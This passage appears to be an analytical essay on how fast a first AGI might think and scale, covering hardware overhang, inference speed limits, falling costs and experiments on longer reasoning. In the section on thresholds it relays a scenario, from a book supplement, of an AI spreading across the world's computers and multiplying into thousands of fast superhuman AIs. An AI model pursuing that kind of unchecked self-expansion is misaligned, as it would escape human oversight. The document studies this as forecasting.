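The incentive version assumes that developers know how to use the hardware they can buy, but they might not. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) describes a situation in which enough computers to run many powerful AIs exist before anyone has written the software. If the software comes first instead, while the hardware it needs is still very expensive, powerful AIs remain rare for a time.

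In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Shulman and Sandberg examined a forecast by several well-known writers on AI that computing power beyond that of a human brain would become cheap within a few decades, and that people would probably develop human-level software within two decades after that. If hardware doubled in power every 18 months over those two decades, the same money would buy about 10,000 times more computing power. An AI that needed as much computing power as a brain would then arrive when there was an enormous surplus of it. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg summarized their argument that an early AI takeoff would probably be slower and more predictable than a late one.

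It is hard to know whether software or hardware will be ready last. In the *AI boxing* thread, one participant estimated that simulating every synapse (connection between nerve cells) in a brain would take about 10^17 operations per second, roughly what the largest supercomputers could already do. The other participant put the figure closer to 10^19, a difference of about ten years of progress at one doubling every 18 months. Neither figure is an estimate of how much computing an AI needs, since an AI doesn't have to copy a brain.

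Chess is a rare case where an overhang can be measured after the fact. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, the modern program Stockfish plays at the same level on an ordinary PC processor from 1994. So cheap hardware that could have played as well existed three years before Deep Blue's victory, and only the program was missing. The post puts the gain from modern algorithms at about two orders of magnitude in computing power, or ten years. Its guess is that future algorithms may use today's hardware better by two or three orders of magnitude. However, chess programs based on neural networks, which are closer to modern AI, lost more of their strength on slow machines. Better programs also arrived over many years, so nobody got the full hundredfold gain at once.

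Two participants in an online discussion in August 2019 disagreed about whether an overhang can produce a sudden jump. One argued that shortly before any AI became very capable by using spare hardware, another AI with slightly worse algorithms or data would have used the same hardware to become almost as capable, so progress would stay gradual. The other replied that the overhang argument assumes a conceptual breakthrough, and that AIs built before it can't use the spare hardware effectively. An AI built after the breakthrough would therefore have a sudden advantage over all earlier ones.

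Both are right, given their assumptions. The reply works if a single discovery makes the difference, but not if that discovery is the last of fifty small ones. AI Impacts uses the example of an audio player to explain why. Once someone has written a better player, millions of people can install it, but on each computer it replaces one that was only slightly worse. Easy copying makes an existing jump bigger but doesn't create one. Human-level AI software written many years ahead of its time would quickly spread to a lot of hardware, but the software itself would already have been a big surprise.

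AI Impacts found that single technological advances worth more than about ten years of earlier progress are rare. It had verified around five and knew of several other likely cases. Its data on chess programs show a jump in 2007 worth slightly more than five years of progress. That history makes a large overhang at AGI seem unlikely, though AI Impacts treated the matter as open. A five-year jump would still matter, because if speed doubles every 18 months, it increases tenfold in five years.

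### Two years of past computing

A reply in the *AI boxing* thread used the hardware limit to argue for a fast first AGI. Imagine a project that always owns the newest computer at a fixed price and has kept it running since computers began. If speed doubles every 18 months, the computer of 18 months ago did half as much per day as today's, and the one before that a quarter. The total, measured in years of work on today's computer, is

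1.5 / ln 2 ≈ 2.2 years

A project that started ten years ago has therefore done only slightly more computing than one that started five years ago. The commenter rounded the total to two years and concluded that if an AI needs 20 years of experience to learn what an adult knows, it must run at least ten times faster than a human to fit all its training into that time. If the developers had to try 100 versions to find one that worked, the AI must run 1,000 times faster to fit those trials in as well.

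The other participant objected to the 20-year figure. Three-year-old children have already learned a lot, and adults spent much of their first 20 years asleep or watching television. If three years of experience is enough, a single training run requires only about 1.4 times human speed, and a hundred trials require about 140 times.

Faster growth makes the effect stronger. If the computing power a project can afford grows fourfold every year, all its past computing equals about 0.7 years of computing at today's rate, and an AI would have to run at 28 times human speed to accumulate 20 years of experience.

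The argument is weakest in its comparison with a child. A child has to live through one moment after another, but a language model learns from many texts in parallel, and developers can try 100 versions on 100 computers at once. The training is therefore evidence that developers have enough computing power to run many copies, but not that one copy can think 1,000 times faster. The argument gives a good reason to expect high throughput when the first AGI arrives, and a much weaker one to expect high serial speed.

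### Thresholds

Some people have treated the incentive version as a plan, arguing that humanity should advance AI as quickly as possible so that the smartest AIs would always need most of the world's computers and could not suddenly multiply. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from If Anyone Builds It, an online supplement to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, rejects this plan, partly because intelligence probably has threshold effects.

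The supplement gives the example of evolution, in which the change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual but still much too fast for other animals to adapt to. Similarly, an AI that filled a large share of the world's computers might be just clever enough to discover better algorithms and chip designs. Soon afterwards there could be a thousand smarter-than-human AIs that think thousands of times faster than people. According to the supplement, there is plenty of room for this because a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb.

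Such gains would come after AGI, so the objection doesn't apply to them. But the AI would have to do research to achieve them, because moving the program to more chips wouldn't be enough. The comparison with a light bulb shows that computers could become far more efficient, but not how long that would take. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the human brain.

A small gain in speed can also matter if it crosses a threshold. A weather model that takes 25 hours to forecast the next day becomes useful if that time is cut to 20 hours. If the first AGI were slightly too slow for a valuable job, a 25% gain in speed might likewise make it useful. AI Impacts' *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (2017) describes a similar case for quality, in which every doubling of hardware adds 20 points of IQ. The returns would look poor, since each step needs twice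 as much added hardware as the last, but 20 points above the smartest human might be enough to solve problems that thousands of scientists have failed to solve.

In its page on discontinuous progress, AI Impacts gives a reason to expect few big surprises of this kind. In its example, guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceed 500 metres per second. Makers whose guns reached only 100 metres per second would then be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to pass the threshold. Bullet speed would jump, but so would the price of the guns, so the gain in value for money would be small. This argument works when developers know the threshold in advance, as they would if it were the length of a day, but nobody knows how capable an AI has to be before it can redesign its own chips.

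AI Impacts also doubts that matching humans is a single threshold. People differ widely in skill, and an AI overtakes them at different times on different tasks.

### The last missing skill

An AI's skills develop unevenly, so it may already be very fast at everything else when it gains the last skill it needs for AGI. A commenter under *Superintelligence 6* read Bostrom as saying that if an AI has vast resources and lacks only the quality of human thought, it will be far beyond human ability as soon as its thinking becomes as good as a person's.

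AI Impacts considered a version of this argument about self-driving cars. By the time these cars were safe enough for every road, they might be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so cycling might suddenly become safer. AI Impacts answered that people can usually adopt the good parts of a new technology early. For instance, drivers already let computers find the route, so self-driving cars won't bring a sudden improvement in navigation. But it accepted that this doesn't work for every skill, and gave speed as an exception. If a computer is fast but can't drive safely, people can't combine its speed with a human driver's steering.

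To see how large the effect could be, suppose a job takes a person 100 hours, and an AI is 100 times faster at every part it can do. A person does the rest, and each part must be finished before the next can start.

| Share of the job a person still does | Total time | Speed compared with a person alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5 hours | 2 times |
| 10% | 10.9 hours | 9 times |
| 1% | 2 hours | 50 times |
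| None | 1 hour | 100 times |

If the AI learns the last tenth of the job all at once, the work becomes about eleven times faster, although the AI itself is no faster than the day before. The same gain comes in stages if the AI learns gradually. Either way, a large part of the benefit of earlier speed gains appears only near the end. This is the best reason to think that the objection can mislead people about when they will notice the gains, even though it is correct about when the gains occurred.

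The example assumes that the AI does the last part as fast as the others. If it can do the last tenth only at human pace, the whole job still takes 10.9 hours, as it did with a person's help, and AGI brings no jump in speed.

Developers can often get an AI to succeed at a hard task by letting it take many more steps, so it may still be slow at the hardest tasks when it first succeeds at them. The first AGI might then have a pace ratio of 1,000 when it summarizes documents and 0.5 when it plans an unfamiliar research project. If so, a gain in speed after AGI would matter most on the tasks where the AI was slow.

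### Computers freed after training

When a lab finishes training a model, it can use the same chips to run copies of it. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that this would free enough hardware for large numbers of fast-thinking AIs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* likewise argues that shortly after AI can do AI research by itself, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are human ones today.

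A rough calculation shows the scale. By a common rule of thumb, training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and running it takes about 2N operations per token. Training therefore costs about three times as much per token as running. Suppose a laboratory trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

30 trillion / 8.64 million ≈ 3.5 million tokens per second during training

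3 × 3.5 million ≈ 10 million tokens per second when the chips run the finished model

The number of weights cancels out, so the result is the same for a small model and a large one. If each copy produced 50 tokens per second, the laboratory could run about 200,000 copies.

The calculation assumes that the chips work as efficiently when they run the model as when they train it, but they often do much less useful arithmetic per second when they generate text one token at a time. At a third of the efficiency, the laboratory could run about 70,000 copies. The rule of thumb also leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text. A competitive laboratory may also want most of the chips to train its next model.

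What the laboratory gains from the end of training is mostly throughput, since each copy still produces only 50 tokens per second.

The model before the AGI had the same advantage. Suppose it had half as many weights and learned from 15 trillion tokens, also in 100 days. By the same rules, the chips that trained it could run it at about 5 million tokens per second. Training the AGI took four times as many operations, so the laboratory must have built a cluster with four times the computing power. That cluster could run the older model at about 21 million tokens per second, twice the AGI's rate. When the laboratory switches to the AGI, it gets better work but half as many tokens per second.

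AI Impacts used this kind of comparison to argue that freed computers don't create a jump by themselves. A new AI usually replaces a slightly worse one that already runs in large numbers. If the older model could do 99% of what the AGI can do, its many copies would already have changed most of the work AI could do.

But the last 1% might be the ability to notice one's own mistakes and keep a long project on course without help. Two hundred thousand copies of the older model would then need people to check their work, and there might be only a few thousand people qualified to do it, too few for the model to make full use of its computers. An AGI that could check its own work would remove that limit for every copy at once, on the same computers.

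## Measurements of how fast AI models run and how much faster they become

The largest estimates of how fast an AI could think come from comparing neurons with transistors, the switches inside a chip. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives one in a footnote. Transistors can switch billions of times per second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times, so transistors are at least ten million times faster. If the work of one neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations in sequence, an AI could still think 10,000 times faster than a person. Bostrom's figures for neurons and processors lead to the same result.

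The footnote describes what is physically possible with 2025 transistors. The thousand operations cover only the signal that a spike carries, not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that this computation is unlikely to need well over a thousand sequential steps on purpose-built circuits.

Language models normally run on general-purpose chips, which make much worse use of their transistors' speed. Ege Erdil explained why in January 2024, in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. An A100, an Nvidia chip for AI, completes a clock cycle in less than a nanosecond. But getting a number from its nearest memory takes about 30 cycles, and from the next nearest 200 to 350. A matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a language model, takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and about 100 microseconds if it is to use the chip efficiently.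 A model with 100 layers might need 200 of these in a row for each token:

200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second

At the A100's clock speed, one token takes about 28 million cycles, which more than cancels the transistor's ten-million-fold speed advantage over a neuron.

In the comments under the clock-speed post, an engineer who works on AI chips argued that a dedicated circuit for every connection could run a model about a million times faster than a brain. A reply pointed out that a single chip with 10^15 such circuits would cover about two square kilometres. The time light takes to cross it would limit the chip to about 300,000 cycles per second, or 300 times the rate the engineer had assumed for the brain. The engineer would have used thousands of smaller chips with optical links, but signals would still take time to travel between them. He also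 doubted that anyone would build such a machine, because slower hardware shared by many users earns more from the same silicon and electricity.

The figure of 10,000 may well be right about what physics allows, but the owners of the first AGI will have to run it on chips already in production.

### What limits the speed of one copy

To produce a token, a chip has to fetch every weight it needs from memory, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. Suppose a model uses 100 gigabytes of weights for each token, and the chip's memory supplies 8 terabytes per second. Reading the weights takes 12.5 milliseconds, so one copy of the model can't produce more than 80 tokens per second. If eight such chips each hold an eighth of the weights, reading them takes about 1.6 milliseconds, which would allow up to 640 tokens per second.

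But the eight chips must combine their partial results after each multiplication before starting the next. Erdil (2025) estimated these delays in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a paper for the research organisation Epoch AI. On Nvidia's H100 chips, each exchange takes at least 6.8 microseconds, however little data is sent, and longer when more chips or machines are involved. Starting each calculation takes another 4 microseconds. The table applies his formula to the example, assuming 100 layers, four exchanges per layer and eight chips per machine.

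| Chips | Reading weights | Exchanges and start-up | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 ms | 1.6 ms | 71 |
| 8 | 1.6 ms | 5.2 ms | 148 |
| 16 | 0.8 ms | 7.2 ms | 125 |
| 64 | 0.2 ms | 11.2 ms | 88 |

Eight chips are only about twice as fast as one, and 64 are slower than eight. Connecting the chips more closely helps somewhat. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* describes racks that connect 72 of the newer Nvidia chips. If all 64 chips in the example counted as one machine, the formula would give about 127 tokens per second, still slower than eight chips.

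Every model therefore has a number of chips at which it runs fastest, regardless of cost. Erdil found that at this number, speed falls roughly with the square root of the model's size and rises with the cube root of memory speed. A model four times as large runs about half as fast, and memory alone would have to be about eight times as fast to double a model's speed.

Many copies can share one reading of the weights, because a chip can use each weight for all of them before it fetches the next. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second and read 3.3 terabytes per second, so at two bytes per weight it can run about 300 copies before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. A chip that runs a single copy leaves more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity idle. Running more copies therefore takes much less extra hardware than running one copy faster.

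Engineers call the number of copies that share a pass the batch size. In practice, a large batch slows each copy down, because the chips have more data to exchange. Each copy also needs its own stored record of the text so far. If ten copies in the example each have a 5-gigabyte record, the single chip must read 150 gigabytes per pass, and its limit falls from 80 tokens per second to 53. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX InferenceXv3* reports that long working sessions take up so much fast memory that operators have to move some of these records to slower memory.

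One technique, speculative decoding, partly avoids the need for a full pass per token. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those before the first one it rejects. The checking rule leaves the probabilities of the output exactly as they would be without the small model. If the large model accepts each draft token 80% of the time and the small model drafts four, Erdil's formula gives

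(1 − 0.8^4) / (1 − 0.8) ≈ 3 tokens per pass

If drafting a token takes a tenth as long as a pass through the large model, the output comes about twice as fast. Longer drafts have diminishing returns because, at this acceptance rate, each pass yields at most five tokens on average.

### Output speeds in 2026

O'Reilly's *This Week in AI* reports that OpenAI's 2026 model GPT-5.6 Sol has an "Ultrafast" mode that produces about 750 tokens per second, roughly 14 times its normal pace. That puts the normal pace at about 54 tokens per second, close to Erdil's calculation for the chips and models of early 2024. Hardware and software improved a great deal over that period, but developers also built more demanding models and had good reason to use better chips to serve more customers.

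The fast mode runs on hardware from Cerebras, which makes giant chips, each from a whole silicon wafer. This design puts memory right next to the arithmetic units and reduces the need to send data between chips, which shortens both of the main delays. *The Economics of LLM Inference* gives a speed of 1,000 tokens per second for a version of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on Cerebras hardware.

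These speeds are strong evidence against the idea that developers will already have used all the available speed gains by the time of the first AGI. OpenAI had a leading model in ordinary service while hardware existed that could run it 14 times faster. If the same were true of the first AGI, its owners could run it about ten times faster without improving the AI itself. They could do this only once, and only if they hadn't used such hardware from the start. They would also need enough of these chips, because copies on ordinary chips would stay slow.

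Customers seem to value speed highly. Erdil could match the speeds that companies offered by assuming that a token's value rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so a token delivered twice as fast is worth about eight times as much. This gives developers a strong incentive to sell fast versions of their models both before and after AGI.

### Human thought in tokens per second

How 750 tokens per second compares with human speed depends on which human activity is measured. *Ultra Instinct* (2025) puts conscious human perception at 10 bits per second, which is one token per second if there are 1,024 possible tokens. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* mentions 10 tokens per second as an older benchmark for "human reading speed". A commenter on the clock-speed post estimates that a fast typist writes about one word per second, while a model at 50 tokens per second writes about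 20 words.

The clock-speed post also makes a very different comparison, estimating that the brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 arithmetic operations per second, while a language model needs between 10^11 and 10^12 per token. In principle, a computer with the brain's capacity could therefore run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second.

| What stands for human thinking speed | Tokens per second | GPT-5.6 Sol at its normal pace | GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode |
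|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious perception | 1 | 54 times faster | 750 times faster |
| Reading | 10 | 5 times faster | 75 times faster |
| The brain's estimated arithmetic | 1,000 to 10,000 | 19 to 185 times slower | 1.3 to 13 times slower |

The same model in the same mode is 750 times faster than a person or 13 times slower, depending on the row. Reading and typing speeds measure how quickly words go in or come out, but someone may think for an hour before writing one line. The perception estimate counts only what reaches consciousness, out of about a billion bits per second from the senses. The arithmetic estimate counts every operation in the brain as if it could go towards producing text. None of these figures measures how many tokens a model needs to do the work a person does in one second of thought, so none can be converted into a pace ratio.

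*LLMs can be faster* argues more modestly from fast chips that no law of nature requires a human-level AI to think at a human pace, and that someone who has only seen a chatbot slowly print its answers may underestimate how fast one could be. This seems right, and it doesn't depend on any conversion between tokens and thoughts.

### How much cheaper a fixed ability becomes

The objection about earlier speed gains does not settle how much an AI improves after it first reaches a given level. Nobody can measure this for AGI yet, but researchers can choose an ability that models already have and track its cost from when it first appeared. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the score and the test. The price data run from April 2023 to March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates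 of 2025*.

These were prices per token, which can mislead because newer models often write many more tokens before they answer. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) instead calculated the cost of running whole tests of hard science questions, competition mathematics and software repairs. They used the number of tokens each model needed and archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value at the time, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. In a September 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI estimated that it fell by a factor of 13 per year.

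Gundlach and colleagues also grouped models by their score on the science questions. Prices fell 31-fold per year in the highest group but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. The first AGI would presumably belong in the highest group, where prices have fallen fastest. Meanwhile, the cost of running the leading models rose 3- to 18-fold per year, because they were bigger and reasoned at greater length. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running one version of its o3 model on a set of visual puzzles. Developers who spend this much to reach a new level have plenty of room to cut costs afterwards.

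*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a much slower decline in price from January 2025 to July 2026. Zhu estimated each model's capability from 64 benchmarks, then tracked the market-wide price per token at constant capability. This price fell by about 40% per year, with wide uncertainty, but didn't fall from January to July 2026. The price per completed task showed no clear decline. This is weak evidence because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier.

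The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues tracked the cheapest ways to reach a given score, while Zhu's index covers everything on sale, including models that few careful buyers would choose. If the first AGI cost $1,000 per hour to run, the choice between these rates would matter a great deal.

| Estimate | Fall in price per year | Years until the AGI costs $10 per hour |
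|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2026) | 13 times | 1.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 5 to 10 times | 2 to 2.9 |
| Zhu | 1.7 times | 9 |

The owners of an AGI would look for the cheapest way to run it, so the faster rates of cost decline are probably the better guide. But if AGI has to match human cost, most of this decline would happen before AGI arrives.

### How much faster a fixed ability becomes

Prices can fall without models getting faster. A company can cut its prices by accepting a smaller profit, or by putting more copies on each chip, which may slow them all down. Gundlach and colleagues used the cheapest supplier at each date, which may not have been a fast one. In *Trends Across the AI Frontier* (2025), Hill-Smith and Cameron, whose company Artificial Analysis tracks AI models, also treat speed and cost as separate limits on what an application can do.

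Erdil estimated that a model with 70 billion weights could run at a maximum of 105 tokens per second on Nvidia's V100, 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100. Nvidia introduced these chips in 2017, 2020 and 2022, so new hardware raised the model's maximum speed by only about 45% in five years. If that speed had doubled every 18 months, the rate several of the forum participants assumed, it would have increased tenfold. At a fixed cost per token, Erdil estimates that speed rises by about 25% with each new generation of chips.

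Better model design has contributed more. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, was stronger on most tests than the original GPT-4 of March 2023. Erdil estimated that with speculative decoding on H100s, DeepSeek-V3 could generate at most 215 tokens per second and GPT-4 at most 106. He relied on an outside account of GPT-4's design. At the speeds he expected companies to choose, he estimated a cost per million tokens of $1.10 for DeepSeek-V3 and $4.53 for GPT-4. The cost fell to about a quarter in 21 months while the maximum speed roughly doubled, as his square-root rule would imply if the whole saving came from a smaller model.

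An older pair of models gives a similar rate of speedup. Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, outperforms GPT-3 from 2020 on most tests. Erdil's simpler formula, which leaves out speculative decoding, gives maximum speeds of 966 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B and 148 for GPT-3, about a 6.5-fold gain in four years. In practice, the fastest supplier using Nvidia chips ran Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens per second.

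In both comparisons, speed increases about 1.5 or 1.6 times per year. If a new generation of chips adds another 25% every two years, AI of a given ability becomes roughly three times faster in the two years after it first appears. At the rates of Gundlach and colleagues, it becomes 25 to 100 times cheaper over the same period. Three times is probably an underestimate, because the later models were better than the ones they replaced, and a developer who only wanted to match the old model could have used an even smaller one. Models that need fewer tokens for the same task would also finish sooner. Still, an AGI that starts at human speed seems more likely to be a few times faster after two years than a thousand times faster, unless its owners can also move it to much faster hardware.

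### What the rest of a data centre can do

One copy of a model needs only a tiny part of a large data centre. The largest data centre Epoch AI knew of had computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s. The table uses Erdil's estimates to show what that many H100s could run, first at the speeds he expected companies to choose and then at maximum speed.

| Model | Tokens per second for each copy | Copies running at once |
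|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, ordinary speed | 61 | 1.5 million |
| GPT-4, maximum speed | 106 | 1,500 |
| DeepSeek-V3, ordinary speed | 116 | 3.2 million |
| DeepSeek-V3, maximum speed | 215 | 50,000 |

Making each copy of GPT-4 about 1.7 times faster would require the data centre to run 99.9% fewer copies. Each remaining copy would use 460 H100s, less than 0.1% of the data centre. Adding more chips to a copy would slow it down, because the extra communication would take more time than the added chips would save.

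The growth of computing power for AI is therefore mostly growth in the number of copies. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power as a whole. This capacity is a measure of throughput, not serial speed. *Situational Awareness Summarized* describes a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, that a few more years of growth would allow as many as 100 million "human-equivalent" AI researchers to run at once. He thought it might also be possible to speed them up, but having more chips is little reason by itself to expect that.

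Many of those chips will also be needed for other work. Epoch AI estimated that customers might want 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second at current prices, and that this demand was growing about tenfold per year. Meeting it would take 4 million to 80 million copies running at 50 tokens per second each. A laboratory that ran its first AGI on every chip it had would have to turn away paying customers or stop training new models.

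The laboratory can still use spare chips to gain speed indirectly, by running copies side by side on independent parts of a problem or by training a smaller model to imitate the AGI. By Erdil's square-root rule, that model would have to be a hundred times smaller to run ten times faster, and it would be useful as a faster AGI only if it could still do the same work.

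## Experiments on what more thinking time achieves

An AI that becomes ten times faster can do in one hour the thinking that used to take it ten. Researchers can therefore estimate how much a speedup would help, without faster hardware, by giving the same AI more time and measuring how much better it does.

Write S(t) for the score an AI reaches after thinking for t hours at its present speed. If it becomes k times faster, and the task consists entirely of thinking, its owners can have either

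the old score, S(t), after t/k hours

or a new score, S(k × t), after t hours.

If an AI works on a task for t hours, running it faster reliably gets the same work done sooner. Using the saved time for more thinking helps only if the AI's score is still rising after t hours. Hutter's theoretical analysis suggested that many programs level off, and experiments can show where.

### Doubling the time in games

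Games make good experiments because a program's thinking time is easy to set and thousands of games give a precise result. Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent should score about 64%, counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 200 points should give 76%, and 400 points 91%.

In 2016 Andreas Strangmüller played the chess program Komodo against a copy of itself that had twice as much time. Chessprogramming wiki's *Match Statistics* gives his results for eight time limits, with 3,000 games at each. These are four of them:

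| Time per game, in seconds (plus a little per move) | Elo gain from doubling | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 against 10 | 144 | 45% | 49% | 6% |
| 160 against 80 | 101 | 33% | 63% | 4% |
| 640 against 320 | 73 | 25% | 70% | 4% |
| 2,560 against 1,280 | 51 | 19% | 77% | 4% |

The eight gains total 766 points. If they can be added this way, which Strangmüller didn't test directly, Komodo with 256 times as much time would score about 99% against a copy of itself with the least time. In chess, then, speed alone can let a program beat an otherwise equal opponent almost every time.

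Each doubling of thinking time helps less than the one before, although the ratings exaggerate the decline. In TalkChess' *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, forum members pointed out that strong players draw more often, which shrinks the rating gap between them. In Strangmüller's shortest match, the side with more time won 7.7 games for every game it lost, and in the longest it won 4.3. When draws are excluded, the gain falls from about 355 points in the shortest match to 254 in the longest, a drop of a little over a quarter, compared with two thirds when draws are counted.

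Draws matter much less in Fog of War chess, a variant in which players can't see all of the opponent's pieces. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports matches of 10,000 games each between two copies of a program called Obscuro, one with twice as much time per move as the other. The copy with more time scored 56.4% when it had an eighth of a second against a sixteenth, and 52.3% when it had 16 seconds against 8. The gain from doubling the time fell from about 45 Elo points to 16, though it was about the same for each of the last three doublings.

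*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) tested much larger changes. Braun trained a chess program for two and a half days on eight graphics chips, then varied how many searches it made before each move. Each search follows a line of play a little further and evaluates the position it reaches.

| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
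| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

At the two largest budgets, the program ran several searches at once. Searches run this way can be less well chosen, so purely serial search might have gained slightly more.

Braun also trained a smaller network, with about a thirteenth as many weights. It needed 100,000 searches to reach a strength of 2,873, roughly what the larger network reached with 1,000 searches. More thinking made up for a worse network, but it took about a hundred times as many searches.

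The speedup a weaker chess program needs to match a stronger one can also grow as games get longer. According to *Useful data*, a page of measurements on the chess program Stockfish, version 14 needs about 6 times as much time as version 17 to play equally well when version 17 has ten seconds per game, and 16 times as much when version 17 has a minute. The newer version makes better use of the extra time.

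*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) found that chess programs gained about 242 Elo points for every tenfold increase in computing power between 1957 and 2019. Some of that gain came from better programming methods rather than hardware. The Komodo test used the same program throughout, and a tenfold increase in thinking time added about 420 points at the fast end of the range and 210 at the slow end.

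### If performance grew faster than hardware

AI Impacts considered what would follow if an AI's performance rose more than in proportion to its hardware. If such an AI matched a person when its hardware cost as much as the person, it would do more than twice as well on twice the hardware, and on 64 times the hardware it might be almost incomparably better at thinking. This is one reason some people expect AI to go quickly from human level to far above it.

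The same assumption also supports the objection. If large amounts of hardware are so productive, a machine that costs as much as a thousand people might do the work of a thousand people well before a small machine can match one person. A sudden jump therefore requires a hardware overhang, in which the software first reaches human level on very little hardware.

AI Impacts had not investigated how performance really grows, and it warned that the answer depends on the measure. In Elo points, for example, Komodo's returns diminish from the start. But if we measure the points it wins for each point it loses, returns grow faster than thinking time for the first two doublings and more slowly for the other six. Doubling its time raised that ratio from 1 to 2.3 in the shortest match, but only to 1.3 in the longest. A claim that returns are "superlinear" is therefore only meaningful if it specifies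 both the measure and the range.

### Longer reasoning in language models

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) controlled how long two open models thought about 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students. If a model was about to finish early, they added "Wait" to its reasoning, which made it continue. When it reached the limit, they made it answer.

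| Tokens of reasoning | DeepSeek-R1-32B | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

At 50 tokens per second, a model generates 2,000 tokens in 40 seconds. With a 40-second deadline, running R1-32B four times faster would raise its accuracy by 16 percentage points, while with a 160-second deadline, doubling its speed would add one or two points. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes the same "Wait" technique, also reports that keeping a model from stopping up to six times produced clear gains, but that these continued only "to some extent".

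The levelling off in Zhou and colleagues' results is more convincing than the fall, because R1-32B's loss of 0.9 points on 60 problems amounts to about half a problem. Their count of changed answers also contains an error, as some totals are smaller than later totals they should include, so their estimate of the exact point where thinking turns harmful deserves little weight. But longer thinking can still do harm. In 54 of the 80 cases they read where R1-32B had abandoned a correct answer, it had explicitly reconsidered the answer and rejected it. On one counting problem, it had the right answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens, but by 8,000 it had reasoned that it must have overcounted and changed the answer to 198.

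In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks designed so that longer reasoning would lower accuracy. In one, the model is told that someone has an apple and an orange, reads irrelevant statements about probability, and is then asked how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time when it barely reasoned, and 85–90% of the time when it reasoned at length. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy dropped from 70% in its shortest attempts to 30% in its longest. OpenAI's o3 was less affected, and when the distractions were computer code, its accuracy generally rose with longer reasoning in the tests that set its thinking budget. Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests. Their results show that more thinking can reduce accuracy, but give little evidence of how often it does in ordinary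 use.

Longer thought helps more on harder problems. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared eight open models, all of which were more accurate on easy problems when their reasoning was short. On hard problems, the models differed widely. Qwen3-32B was right 22% of the time in its shorter attempts and 45% in its longer ones, while DeepSeek R1 fell from 61% to 48%. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to how developers trained the models. However, the models set the length of each attempt, and a long attempt may simply be one in which the model got stuck.

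A faster AI can still give the answer it reached after 8,000 tokens, only sooner. But if it can't tell when further thought has stopped helping, it will waste some of its extra time or even end up with a worse answer.

### One long chain or many attempts

A laboratory with more chips can usually run more copies of an AI much more easily than it can run one copy faster, so it matters whether many short attempts can replace one long one. Agarwal and colleagues count total tokens across all attempts separately from sequential tokens, which must be generated one after another. Eight parallel attempts of 1,000 tokens each use as many tokens as one chain of 8,000, but can finish in an eighth of the time.

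Ordinary models often do better with many parallel attempts than with one long line of reasoning. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports that, when a model had 16,000 tokens to use, several parallel lines of reasoning reached about 22% more accuracy than a single line that was repeatedly extended. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reviews earlier methods in which a model builds each new answer on its last one, and finds no demonstration that they beat parallel attempts with off-the-shelf models. One reason it gives is that the model keeps returning to the same answers. A slower AI with enough copies may therefore match a faster one on such problems, and may even finish first.

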